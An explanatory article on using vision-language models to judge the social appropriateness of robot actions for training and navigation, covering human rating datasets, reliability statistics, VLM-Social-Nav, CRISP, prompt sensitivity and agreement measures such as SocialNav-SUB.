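# Vision-language models as judges of social appropriateness in robot training

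## What is being judged, and how people have judged it

Robots have begun to share corridors, pavements and living rooms with people, so developers must decide how they should behave as they travel. One recent approach uses a vision-language model (VLM) for part of that decision. A VLM is trained on images and text, and answers questions about pictures or video frames in words. Developers show it what a robot did near people, or what it might do next, ask how acceptable that is, and train the robot on the answers. Before VLMs, such answers came from raters, people who look at a robot's behaviour and judge it. Raters' answers are still the reference for any substitute.

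Suppose a delivery robot comes down an office corridor where two colleagues stand talking, one near each wall. It can drive between them, go behind one of them, or wait until they move. All three options avoid a collision and get the parcel delivered, though waiting takes longer. Most onlookers would still mind the first more than the second, and they would probably disagree about the third, since a robot parked beside a conversation also intrudes on it. If the two people were instead strangers reading their phones, driving between them at the same distances would be unremarkable. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same case, in which a robot needs to establish whether two people are in conversation in order to pass politely between them.

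The three options differ in social appropriateness, meaning how acceptable people find a robot's action in a given situation, apart from whether the action is physically safe or completes the task. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes appropriateness in general as guiding conduct by prescribing some behaviours and proscribing others. On this account, norms guide conduct among strangers, and conventional approval and disapproval keep those norms in force. If that is right, we learn whether an action is appropriate by finding out whether people approve of it, and measurements of distance or speed cannot settle the matter alone.

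Safety and task success are easier to measure than politeness or comfort, because an engineer can record whether the robot arrived and count what it hit. Politeness, as Francis and colleagues point out, often needs human evaluation, and researchers often define comfort in terms of human reactions. A robot can also do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) observe in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* that a robot may reach its destination efficiently and still fail because it cut in front of someone or entered their personal space. A robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe and offends nobody, but it fails its task.

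### The principles of social navigation

Francis and colleagues wrote their guidelines after a 2022 symposium at which researchers could not agree on what makes navigation "social". Their proposed definition is a robot that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, and perhaps improves. They break this down into eight principles:

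1. Safety: do no harm to people, other robots or the surroundings.
2. Comfort: cause no annoyance or stress.
3. Legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot is trying to do.
4. Politeness: be considerate, for instance by not cutting people off, or by saying "excuse me" where a narrow hallway forces the robot close to someone.
5. Social competency: follow the local norms for sharing space, such as the side on which people pass.
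6. Understanding other agents: predict what people are doing and make room for it.
7. Proactivity: take the initiative when two parties would otherwise block each other, for instance by proposing that a person enter the lift first.
8. Contextual appropriateness: behave properly for the setting, the culture, the task and the people present.

The list is wider than social appropriateness as defined above, since it begins with physical safety. The last principle also works differently from the rest. Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as objectives that the robot should pursue alongside its main goal, and context as whatever decides how much each of them counts at a given moment. One can write this as a sum,

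total = G + w₁(c)·P₁ + w₂(c)·P₂ + … + w₇(c)·P₇,

where G is progress on the task, each P is the degree to which the robot satisfies one principle, and the weights w depend on the context c. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a hospital doctor should have a low weight on politeness. One that carries the mail through the same hospital should not.

Nobody has a table of these weights, and according to the same paper, how best to combine several measures into one remains an open problem. A human rater doesn't need explicit weights. Someone who gives a robot two points out of five has already weighed closeness against hurry and everything else in view, without having to say how. That is much of the appeal of an overall rating, and it explains why developers ask a VLM for the same kind of answer.

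### Ratings of a robot at home

MannersDB is a public collection of such ratings for household actions. To build it, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (*Mind Your Manners!*, 2022) used the Unity game engine to generate 1,000 still scenes of a robot in the same living room. They varied the number of adults, children and animals, how people were grouped, which way everyone faced and whether music was playing. They sampled positions and orientations uniformly to cover a wide range of proxemics, the distances people keep from one another and find comfortable.

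For each scene, raters considered sixteen actions, eight within a circle drawn around the robot and eight along an arrow pointing away from it. Both sets include vacuuming, mopping and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or big objects. Picking things up appears only with the circle, and starting a conversation only with the arrow. Tjomsland and colleagues recruited English speakers through a crowdsourcing platform and collected fifteen sets of answers per scene, on a scale from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Raters also explained their scores in their own words and answered a control question, whether the picture showed a child or an animal, meant to catch people who were not looking. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024), which later used the same data, reports 750 scenes and 11,050 annotations. Tjomsland and colleagues also used 750 scenes to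 train and test their own models.

Distance mattered most for the intrusive actions. Raters found vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects more appropriate as the robot moved away from the nearest person, while carrying drinks or small objects depended much less on distance. Every action except starting a conversation scored lower when the robot stood inside a group of people, the situation in these data most similar to the corridor scene. Raters found a conversation most appropriate when the robot and person faced each other, but preferred the other actions when neither faced the other.

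Crowdworkers rated starting a conversation as most appropriate when the robot was at the closest range, and the scores fell steadily with distance. This was unexpected, because earlier studies had suggested that people first want a robot at the distance they keep from acquaintances, and let it come nearer only after some experience with it. Scores should therefore have been low at very close range and peaked somewhat further out. A possible reason for the difference is that the crowdworkers were looking at a picture, not standing forty centimetres from a robot that was addressing them. Francis and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for reports from people who experience the scene directly. A VLM that receives a picture also lacks that experience, so the same doubt applies to its verdicts.

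### How far the raters agree

Tjomsland and colleagues report two reliability coefficients, 0.885 for the actions within the circle and 0.851 for those along the arrow. It is tempting to read these as rates of agreement between people, which they are not. They are values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency: how far several measurements that belong together rise and fall together. For k items,

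α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of their total).

By a common rule of thumb, an alpha above 0.70 is good. The paper gives one value for each set of eight actions, so the items are presumably the actions. If so, a high alpha means that where mopping scores well, vacuuming and the rest tend to score well too. This can happen because a scene suits every action or because a rater is lenient about everything. Alpha does not measure whether two people would give the same picture the same score.

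The paper reports the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each action. ICC(1,1) is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from differences between scenes; the rest is variation among people rating the same scene. ICC(1,k) is the corresponding share for the average of k people's ratings.

| Action | ICC(1,1), single rater | ICC(1,k), averaged raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor (circle) | 0.339 | 0.860 |
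| Vacuum cleaning (circle) | 0.317 | 0.848 |
| Carrying big objects (circle) | 0.256 | 0.805 |
| Starting a conversation (arrow) | 0.111 | 0.600 |
| Carrying small objects (circle) | 0.087 | 0.533 |
| Carrying drinks (circle) | 0.048 | 0.378 |

A formula connects the two columns:

ICC(1,k) = k × ICC(1,1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1,1)).

For vacuuming, a single rater's score has a reliability of 0.317, and averaging twelve raters' scores raises it to 0.848. The nominal number of raters is fifteen, but the published pairs of values fit twelve, so the calculation probably used fewer ratings per scene. Less than a third of the variation in one person's scores reflects differences between scenes, compared with about 85% for the average of twelve. The average is more reliable because individual disagreements cancel out, but the raters still disagree.

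For carrying drinks, even the average score has a weak ICC. If nearly everyone finds a robot with a tray more or less acceptable wherever it stands, scores hardly differ between scenes, and the ICC is low even without much disagreement between people. Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that such actions are both less intrusive and more ambiguous. Whatever the reason, one person's score for carrying drinks provides very little information about the scene.

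Later work handles the disagreement in different ways. *Mind the Context* (2026) averages all the ratings of an image into a single set of scores and treats that as the ground truth. Doğan and colleagues instead compute how much raters vary on each action in a scene, and sort the scenes into "certain" ones, where people tend to agree, and "uncertain" ones. Keeping the variation seems the more honest way to test a substitute for human raters, because a judge can match the average closely and still be wrong about what the person in the room finds appropriate.

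### Why developers want a substitute

MannersDB+, the successor dataset, used 9,238 annotators to rate 1,000 scenes for each of three robots. Researchers needed another set of scenes and ratings to move from homes to offices, and *Mind the Context* uses 1,000 of those scenes, with just one of the robots. All of these scenes are static images. Navigation has its own human-rated dataset, SocNav1. Manso, Nunez and colleagues (2020) warned in *SocNav1* that contributors to such a dataset will very frequently disagree to some extent, and that the number of variables to consider is undetermined and depends on culture. *StARS* (2026) uses both MannersDB+ and SocNav1 to model what particular users find appropriate.

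Not every situation needs its own raters. A small neural network that Tjomsland and colleagues fitted to MannersDB predicted the scores in 100 unseen scenes with a typical error of about half a point on the five-point scale. But those scenes came from the same living room, and the network's input was 29 numbers from the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest child, rather than an image. A robot in a real hallway has a camera image but no such list of numbers, and the hallway may contain something that the list leaves out. A VLM takes the image directly, and a developer can ask it about a hospital ward without first collecting ratings of hospital wards.

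Training makes judging harder because the robot's behaviour keeps changing. A policy is the learned rule by which a robot picks its next action from what it senses. A common way to produce one is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things out, usually in simulation. A program scores what the robot did with a number called the reward, then changes the policy so that actions with a high reward become more frequent. The new policy produces different actions that need scores, and ratings collected in advance may concern behaviour that the robot has since dropped. People cannot keep rating new behaviour for long. Francis and colleagues call surveys arguably the best measure of social navigation, but also expensive, slow and hard to scale, with results that can vary a good deal in small studies. They add that asking people for feedback more often further disturbs the situation being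 measured. They recommended looking for cheaper proxies, though in 2023 they judged that those learned from human data were not ready for adoption.

Developers can also have people demonstrate good behaviour instead of rating it. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) contains 8.7 hours of such demonstrations. Four people used joysticks to steer two robots, a legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal, through ordinary crowds along 25 miles of the University of Texas campus in Austin. The dataset has 138 trajectories with labels for twelve kinds of encounter, including 38 cases of passing a group in conversation. In a test with fourteen participants, a policy that imitated these drivers scored 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance, against 2.86 for a standard route planner. The gap was somewhat wider on a separate question about how safe participants felt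 (4.71 against 2.89). This suggests that people can feel safer around a robot when they also feel it is being considerate, and collision counts measure neither feeling.

Demonstrations are a limited source of reward because they show what a considerate driver did but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in this field, notes that SCAND has no logs pairing actions with rewards, and concludes that no existing dataset fully supports learning a social policy from start to finish. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between two of their drivers using ten seconds of driving. It was 74% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and they took this as evidence that there is more than one considerate way to drive. They also caution that data from a single American city may reflect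 local habits such as keeping to the right.

When a VLM replaces the rater, developers show it an action, as a picture or a series of frames, and ask a question about it. The model returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice among several actions, a preference between two, or a written criticism. Developers turn these verdicts into a reward, often by fitting a reward model to them, and train the policy to increase that reward. The robot can then use the trained policy around people without the VLM. This helps because, according to Cai and colleagues, a VLM often takes between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds to answer, while a robot moving near people commonly has to update its plan at least ten times a second.

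## How a model is shown a scene and asked for a verdict

A single picture from the delivery robot's camera can show that the two colleagues in the corridor are facing each other and that one is holding a cup of coffee, but not whether she is about to step backwards. A developer must decide how much of the scene to give the VLM, in what form, and what kind of answer to ask for. The VLM has no basis for judging the robot's speed if nothing in the input conveys it, and it can't reject every option if the question requires it to pick one.

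### What the model receives

The simplest input is one frame from the robot's own camera and a written question. *VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a frame and includes the robot's current speed and heading in the question, because the picture shows neither. One frame takes little compute to process and is often enough to recognise a doorway or a raised hand. But the model has to guess from posture which way people are walking, and it gets no information about anyone outside the frame. Cai and colleagues report that a system restricted to the current frame failed when the relevant social context lay beyond the camera's view.

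A sequence of frames restores some of the motion. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well VLMs understand scenes from the SCAND recordings, uses 2.5 seconds of video at four frames a second. It marks each pedestrian with a numbered, coloured circle, so that it is clear which person in a crowd a question refers to. More frames take longer to process, so developers thin them out. *The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, 2026), which has a VLM criticise robot gestures, captures a waving arm only at the moments when it stops to change direction. This keeps the number of pictures low and shows how far the arm swings, but it removes the tempo, so a slow wave and a frantic one produce the same stills.

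Munje and colleagues also give the model an overhead map alongside the camera images. A tracking program estimates each person's position from the video, and the robot's record of its own movement is used to place those positions on a common map. The map makes distances between people easier to judge, since perspective distorts them in the images. But it leaves out faces and gestures, and any tracking errors carry over into the model's input. Not every model uses the map. Without it, GPT-4o's rate of agreement with people on questions about movement fell from 0.51 to 0.44, while Gemini 2.0's stayed at 0.46.

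Depth matters because proxemics is about distances, and a colour photograph shows them only indirectly. Many robots carry a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, but its readings don't necessarily reach the VLM. In VLM-Social-Nav they go only to the part of the program that avoids obstacles. A model can also be trained to judge depth. Cai and colleagues describe SpatialVLM, which learns to estimate distances and sizes from an ordinary image using a large set of questions generated from real photographs, and SpatialRGPT, which adds depth information about regions that a user marks. These models may be better at telling a gap of forty centimetres from one of a metre, but they would still have to judge whether the people on either side of the gap are talking to each other.

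A developer can also draw candidate paths on the image and number them, so that the VLM can answer with one exact route instead of a vague direction like "go left". In a similar system by Fang and colleagues, described in the survey by Cai and colleagues, other software first computes paths that avoid collisions, and the VLM picks the one it rates as socially preferable. The drawn paths do not show when the robot will reach each point, which matters if somebody is walking across. The VLM is also limited to the candidates it is given, so if they all pass between the two colleagues, it cannot choose a route around them.

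Some researchers leave out the picture. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes MannersDB's living-room scenes in sentences, stating for instance that the room contains six people and that four of them form a group with a radius of 0.92 metres. A language model without vision can then judge whether the robot should vacuum there. Because the description gives exact numbers and rules out misperception, it tests what a model knows about manners separately from what it can make out in an image. But it has the same limits as the simulator numbers that Tjomsland and colleagues gave their network, because a robot in a real home has no such list, and the list would probably leave out details like the cup of coffee.

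Sound can reveal what a camera misses, such as voices behind a closed door. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) gives the model two images and an audio recording of a scene, and asks it to rate actions an artificial agent might take there.

### Scores, choices and preferences

In one scenario from that paper, the agent's task is to clean an office at three o'clock, but a meeting is in progress. The prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 5, on the same scale as in MannersDB, for each of five actions. The paper prints one model's answers beside its reference ratings:

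| Action | Reference rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 4.25 | 2 |
| Knock | 3.5 | 2 |
| Wait one minute | 2.75 | 3 |
| Reschedule for an hour later | 4.5 | 5 |
| Start cleaning | 1.25 | 1 |

The model identified the best and worst actions but rated both approaching the door and knocking far too low. Its average error was 0.95 points. This is only one example, but it also shows a drawback of whole-number ratings. The model gave both actions a 2, although the reference ratings put approaching the door well above knocking, so a robot in training would not learn from these scores which of the two is better.

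There is a way to get finer scores from the same question. Before a language model produces its next word, it computes a probability for every word it might produce. (Strictly these are tokens, which can be words or pieces of words.) If the answer is to be a rating, one can take the probabilities of the five possible ratings and compute the expected score:

expected score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5).

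Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5, and none to 1. The expected score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.8. For another action, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, for an expected score of 4.4. A model that printed only its most likely rating would give both actions a 4. Doğan and colleagues use the expected score to rate household scenes described in text. If some of the probability goes to words that are not ratings, the five ratings' probabilities add up to less than one, and the score is too low unless it is divided by their total.

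The expected score hides disagreement, as an average of people's ratings does. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3.0. The probabilities also describe the model's output, so a value of 0.2 on "very appropriate" is not evidence that one in five people would choose that rating unless someone has checked the probabilities against people's ratings.

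*TOPReward* (2026) uses no rating scale. It concerns robots that handle objects and does not address social behavior. The VLM receives a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing a certain task, and the score is the probability that the model's next word is "True". This avoids asking the model for well-calibrated numbers. The statement could instead be about politeness, but the score would be harder to interpret. Whether a robot has folded a towel is more or less a yes-or-no matter, whereas politeness has degrees, so a probability of 0.6 might mean that the robot was fairly polite or that the model was uncertain.

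Both methods need the probabilities, which some commercial providers don't give. A developer without them can ask the same question many times and average the answers. In the example above, the average of ten answers would have a standard error of about 0.28 points and would cost ten times as much as a single answer.

A choice among candidate actions is easier to obtain and check. In the office example, the model would answer "reschedule" without indicating that knocking is tolerable but starting to clean is not. That may be enough for a robot that only needs its next move, but it is not enough for training because, like a demonstration, it doesn't rate the alternatives.

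To obtain a preference label, the developer shows the VLM two behaviours and asks which is better. A comparison can rank two behaviours that would both have scored 4, and it is unaffected if the model tends to give high scores. But the number of questions grows quickly, since ten behaviours form 45 pairs, and the label does not show how large the difference is. The order of the two behaviours may also influence the answer, so a careful developer would ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and distrust any label that changes. Cai and colleagues mention preference learning as one alternative to hand-written rewards, which need delicate tuning to balance following a path against keeping clear of people.

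### VLM-Social-Nav: a recommendation turned into a cost

Song and colleagues ask the VLM what the robot should do, rather than asking it to judge the robot's options, and then penalise each option according to how far it departs from the answer. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot 2, uses a standard planner called the dynamic window approach (DWA), which compares the motions available to the robot and picks the one with the lowest cost. The penalty is an added term in that cost.

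1. A fast object detector scans the camera images for people, doors and gestures. As long as it finds none, the social cost is zero and the planner works as usual.
2. A detection triggers a query to GPT-4V, a VLM made by OpenAI. The query contains the image, the robot's heading and speed, and some reminders about etiquette, such as moving to the right when passing a person.
3. GPT-4V answers in a fixed form, with one of three directions (left, straight, right) and one of four speeds (slow down, speed up, constant, stop).
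4. The program converts these words into numbers. The speed word becomes a change to the current speed, and the direction word becomes a turning rate. The result is a recommended speed v_h and a recommended turning rate ω_h.
5. For each candidate motion, with speed v and turning rate ω, the planner computes

social cost = w_l × |v − v_h| + w_a × |ω − ω_h|,

total cost = α × goal cost + β × obstacle cost + γ × social cost.

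The robot then carries out the motion with the lowest total. The weights w_l and w_a set how much a deviation in speed counts relative to a deviation in turning, and α, β and γ set how much each of the three concerns contributes to the total.

Suppose w_l and w_a are both 1 and the VLM's answer translates into 0.3 metres per second with a left turn of 0.2 radians per second. A candidate that goes straight ahead at 0.8 m/s has a social cost of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. One that goes 0.4 m/s with the recommended turn has a social cost of 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. But the faster motion probably brings the robot closer to its goal. If γ is also 1, the robot will still drive straight ahead whenever doing so lowers the combined goal and obstacle terms by more than 0.6. Song and colleagues chose this arrangement because VLMs make mistakes and they considered it unsafe to let one decide alone.

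The cost measures distance from a single recommended motion, which is not quite the same as how much people would mind the motion. Candidates at 0.2 m/s and 0.4 m/s get the same cost, although the person in front of the robot may well prefer the slower one. Passing her on the other side with plenty of room could be acceptable and still get a higher cost than either.

Song and colleagues tested the system indoors in four situations, each with one person: meeting the robot head-on, meeting it head-on and gesturing for it to stop, crossing its path at a right angle, and coming through a narrow doorway. In each situation, seven participants encountered each method three times, in shuffled order. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements such as "The robot obstructed my path" on a five-level scale, and the researchers reversed the scale for negative statements. The researchers also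 counted cases where someone had to step in to prevent a collision as collisions.

| Situation | Collisions in 21 runs, DWA alone | Collisions in 21 runs, with VLM | Participants' score, DWA alone | Participants' score, with VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on with stop gesture | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

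A third method, a policy that imitated the drivers in SCAND, did worse than both, with 37 collisions in 84 runs and scores between 2.23 and 2.80.

The paper's main result is a 27.38-percentage-point improvement in average success rate over DWA alone. The stop gesture accounts for 25 of those points, because success there meant reacting to the gesture, and DWA relied on lidar and could not recognise a raised hand. In the other three situations, DWA alone already reached its goal in about 97% of runs. The fall in collisions, from 22 to 6 across all 84 runs, is better evidence of the recommendations' value. Most of DWA's collisions happened when it got in someone's way, for instance by crossing in front of them. At the doorway, it often found no plan and froze, which looked much like waiting politely.

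It's hard to say how much of this is social judgement by the VLM, because the robot mostly passed people on the right, as the prompt instructed. Song and colleagues present such instructions as an advantage, since a developer in a country where people keep left can change one line of text. They also note that "left" and "right" may be too crude once several groups are present. The VLM takes two to three seconds on average to answer. At 0.28 m/s, the speed in their sample prompt, the robot covers 56 to 84 centimetres in that time, while someone walking towards it at an ordinary pace covers roughly three or four metres.

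VLM-Social-Nav steers a planner while the robot is driving and does not train any model. The robot therefore needs a new answer from GPT-4V each time it encounters a pedestrian.

### CRISP: criticism in words

Unlike a score, a written criticism can identify what is wrong with an action. Lim and colleagues built CRISP (Critique-and-Replan for Interactive Social Presence) around such criticism. It produces gestures for robots in simulation, such as waving back at someone or cheering when a person dances. CRISP uses GPT-4o wherever it needs a language model or a VLM, so the same model plans and criticises each gesture.

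CRISP starts with a file that describes the robot's body, from which the model extracts the joints and how far each can move. It plans a response to the situation in timed steps and turns each step into joint positions. A simulator runs the result and saves still images, each as a full view and a close-up. The VLM then receives the images and the situation, but not the plan, and comments on whether the gesture is socially appropriate, human-like and complete. For example, its feedback might be that a greeting needs some wrist movement. Next it looks for the earliest step in the plan that caused the problem and proposes to adjust, delete or add a joint command.

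CRISP uses numerical scores only at this stage. The program tries three values for the joint, two in the direction the criticism suggests and one in the opposite direction in case the criticism was wrong. The VLM scores each from 1 to 10: 8 or more for a successful movement, 5 to 7 for one that goes the right way but not far enough, and 1 or 2 for one that goes the opposite way. A score of 8 or more ends the search. Otherwise, the program draws three new values around the best one so far, closer to it if its score was at least 5 and further away if it was lower. If the best score is 2 or less, CRISP looks for a different joint. The scores measure whether the arm moved as the criticism suggested. The social judgement is made entirely in the text, and the search follows it even if it is mistaken.

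To evaluate CRISP, Lim and colleagues showed 50 people from English-speaking countries videos of five simulated robots, from a duck-like toy to a humanoid, in four situations each. Every participant watched three of the robots and rated each clip from 1 to 7 on how understandable, appropriate and likeable the behaviour was. CRISP averaged 4.5 overall, against 3.79 for the same system without criticism and replanning, and 3.4 for an adapted version of GenEM, an earlier method. On appropriateness, the averages were 4.64, 3.84 and 3.46. The comparison with the stripped-down version is more informative because the two systems differ only in criticism and replanning. The 0.8-point gain in appropriateness is substantial, though 4.64 is still not far above the scale's midpoint of 4.

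Criticism did not help in every scene. When a person looked sad in front of the duck-like robot, GenEM scored 4.4 and CRISP 3.9. GenEM also did better when someone cowered before TIAGo, a two-armed robot. Lim and colleagues suggest that people want different responses in these situations, some comfort and others a joke. If so, more rounds of criticism won't help, because the critic pushes the gesture towards one idea of a good response.

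In a smaller test, ten evaluators watched five videos of a humanoid returning a wave for CRISP and for each of four altered versions. On average, they counted 4.6 of CRISP's five waves as successful. Without the close-ups, the average fell to 2.6, presumably because a wrist is hard to make out in a picture of a whole robot. Giving the model pictures from several angles at regular intervals used four times as many images and resulted in an average of 3.7. The worst version, which revised the entire plan after each criticism instead of a single step, averaged 0.9. The test covered only one fairly simple gesture.

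Replanning takes ten to twenty minutes, so CRISP can only prepare gestures in advance. It improves one gesture at a time and does not train a policy, though Lim and colleagues propose using its output as training data. To use the criticism as a reward, someone would have to convert the text into numbers or preferences. Free text also takes a lot of work to check. *Social-LLaVA* (2025), which fine-tuned a model to describe and explain social scenes, relied on fifteen people to grade the written answers. In one of its examples, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro advised a robot to continue through a narrow passage, where it would have blocked a person's way.

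### When the question is repeated or reworded

A model that picks its words at random, weighted by their probabilities, can give different verdicts on the same picture. With the probabilities from the earlier example (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2), two answers to the same question would match 34% of the time. Developers can largely prevent such differences by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, as Lim and colleagues did. The model then nearly always gives its most likely answer, in this case a 4. The underlying uncertainty remains, so a small change in the image or the question could still shift the probabilities enough to produce a 3.

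Few studies in this field report figures on how consistently a model answers a repeated question. Song and colleagues mention that GPT-4V answered with "high consistency" in a preliminary comparison but give no number, and Munje and colleagues put each question to each model only once. The most useful evidence comes from *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), in which a robot consults a VLM when a person's position or gaze suggests interest. The study compared self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the answers are compared, with self-critique, in which the model reviews its own answer. An expert who had also helped annotate the original data judged 65 of 108 descriptions of gaze clips (60%) correct for each method, but the methods were right about different clips. Self-consistency also flagged 22 clips as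 highly uncertain, while self-critique flagged 11. A robot trained on the verdicts would therefore learn different things depending on the method.

Changes to the prompt that have nothing to do with the scene also affect a model's answers. *TOPReward* found that formatting the question as a chat conversation could substantially reduce performance. Munje and colleagues normally included a model's earlier answers about a scene with each new question. When they left those answers out, GPT-4o's agreement with people on social questions fell from 0.47 to 0.35.

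In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) varied the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the image and the question. The basic version describes the model as an assistant specialising in socially compliant navigation. Nine variants add an instruction to compete with humans, other AI systems or the model's own past self. Some of these also ask the model to explain its reasoning, or both its perception and its reasoning. The model had to choose one of six movements, and Xiao and Yamasaki counted how often its choice matched the dataset's label.

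With no system prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly for 33 of 60 images in one dataset and 85 of 160 in another. The basic prompt lowered these scores to 30 and 80. The best variant, which asked the model to reason and to compete against humans, raised them to 38 and 90. Xiao and Yamasaki conclude that competition against humans works best for GPT-4o and competition against other AI systems worst. The evidence for that ranking is weak, since the paper reports no repeated runs. With 60 images, a score of 33 has a standard error of about four, so chance could account for most of the difference. A safer conclusion is that a sensible-sounding instruction may not help.

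The effects were much larger for three small models that Xiao and Yamasaki fine-tuned, and they did not follow the same pattern. The wording that worked best for GPT-4o reduced the correct answers of a model built on Microsoft's Phi-2 from 27 to 18 out of 60. Another model, built on TinyLlama, chose the right movement for 43 of 160 images when the prompt mentioned competing against other AI systems, and for 90 when an otherwise identical prompt mentioned the model's past self. Some of that gap may come from the fine-tuning itself, if each wording had its own training run. The model's written reasoning was about equally similar to the reference text with the worse prompt (0.759) and the better one (0.761), so a developer who looked only at the explanations would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

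## How well the verdicts agree with human raters

Xiao and Yamasaki counted a verdict as correct if it matched the label in the dataset, which assumes that every scene has one right answer. Suppose five people watch the delivery robot approach the two colleagues in the corridor. Three think it should wait, and two would rather it went behind one of the colleagues. A judge that answers "go behind" disagrees with the majority but agrees with two of the five people, so it does better than a judge that sends the robot between the colleagues, which none of the five chose.

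### Measuring agreement when people disagree

Munje and colleagues give partial credit in such cases. Their basic measure, Probability of Agreement (PA), is the chance that a rater picked at random gave the same answer as the judge. For N questions,

PA = (1/N) × Σ (raters who gave the judge's answer ÷ all raters of that question).

The consensus-weighted form (CWPA) compares the judge's answer with the most popular one:

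CWPA = (1/N) × Σ (raters who gave the judge's answer ÷ raters who gave the most popular answer).

With five raters and two possible answers, a single question contributes the following:

| How the raters split | Judge's answer | PA | CWPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | Majority | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 1 | Minority | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 2 | Majority | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 to 2 | Minority | 0.4 | 0.67 |

A judge can reach a PA of 1.0 only if the raters are unanimous on every question. It gets the highest possible PA by giving the most popular answer each time, and CWPA measures how close it comes to that maximum. But the most popular answer gets full credit under CWPA even when raters barely preferred it, so a judge can have a CWPA near 1.0 while many people disagree with it. PA is a better measure of how likely the next person the robot meets is to agree with the judge.

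A developer also needs to know what score people would get. One benchmark is the average score of each rater against the other raters, and another is the score of the majority answer. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a large group splits 60 to 40 over whether the robot should wait. Two people picked at random agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so the average person has a PA of 0.52, while the majority answer has a PA of 0.6. A judge that scores 0.55 over many such questions agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, but less often than the majority answer does.

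The fair benchmark depends on what the VLM would replace. A developer who would otherwise pay one rater per clip should compare it with the average person. But researchers usually collect several ratings, because averaging makes them much more reliable, as it did in MannersDB. A VLM that replaces a panel should be compared with the majority answer. Asking one model several times is not equivalent to asking a panel, because a model that misreads a scene will probably misread it in much the same way again.

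### SocialNav-SUB

Munje and colleagues built their benchmark, SocialNav-SUB, from 60 SCAND scenes, favouring those with large crowds, people close to the robot and a lot of sideways movement. The scenes contain 399 labelled pedestrians, with one to thirteen in each. The benchmark has three multiple-choice questions about the robot and its goal for each scene and twelve about each pedestrian, for a total of 4,968. The spatial questions ask where people and the goal are at a given moment, the spatiotemporal ones ask how people and the robot move, and the social ones ask who is responding to whom and how.

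The raters were 153 people in the United States, recruited online, and at least five of them rated each scene. They saw the same annotated images and overhead maps as the models.

| Who answered | PA, all questions | PA, spatial | PA, spatiotemporal | PA, social | CWPA, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based program | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
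| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the VLMs, agreed with raters slightly more often than the average person did, but much less often than the majority answer did. It also scored below a program that has no information about social norms and only checks whether a line from the robot to its goal crosses a line along the pedestrian's path. If the lines cross, the program's answers are that the person is in the way, that the person affects the robot's movement, and that the robot should avoid the person. If they don't cross, its answer is presumably that neither needs to take account of the other.

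The program had the advantage of working from the coordinates that the tracking software produced, while the VLMs had to read the same positions off a map. The overall gap of 0.02 is also less certain than the reported standard errors of 0.01 or less suggest. Munje and colleagues calculated these as if the questions were independent, but a model that loses track of one pedestrian can get all twelve questions about that person wrong. The gap on social questions, 0.71 against 0.66, is more convincing. A developer whose robot already tracks people could use these rules with almost no extra effort, so a VLM is worth using only if it outperforms them.

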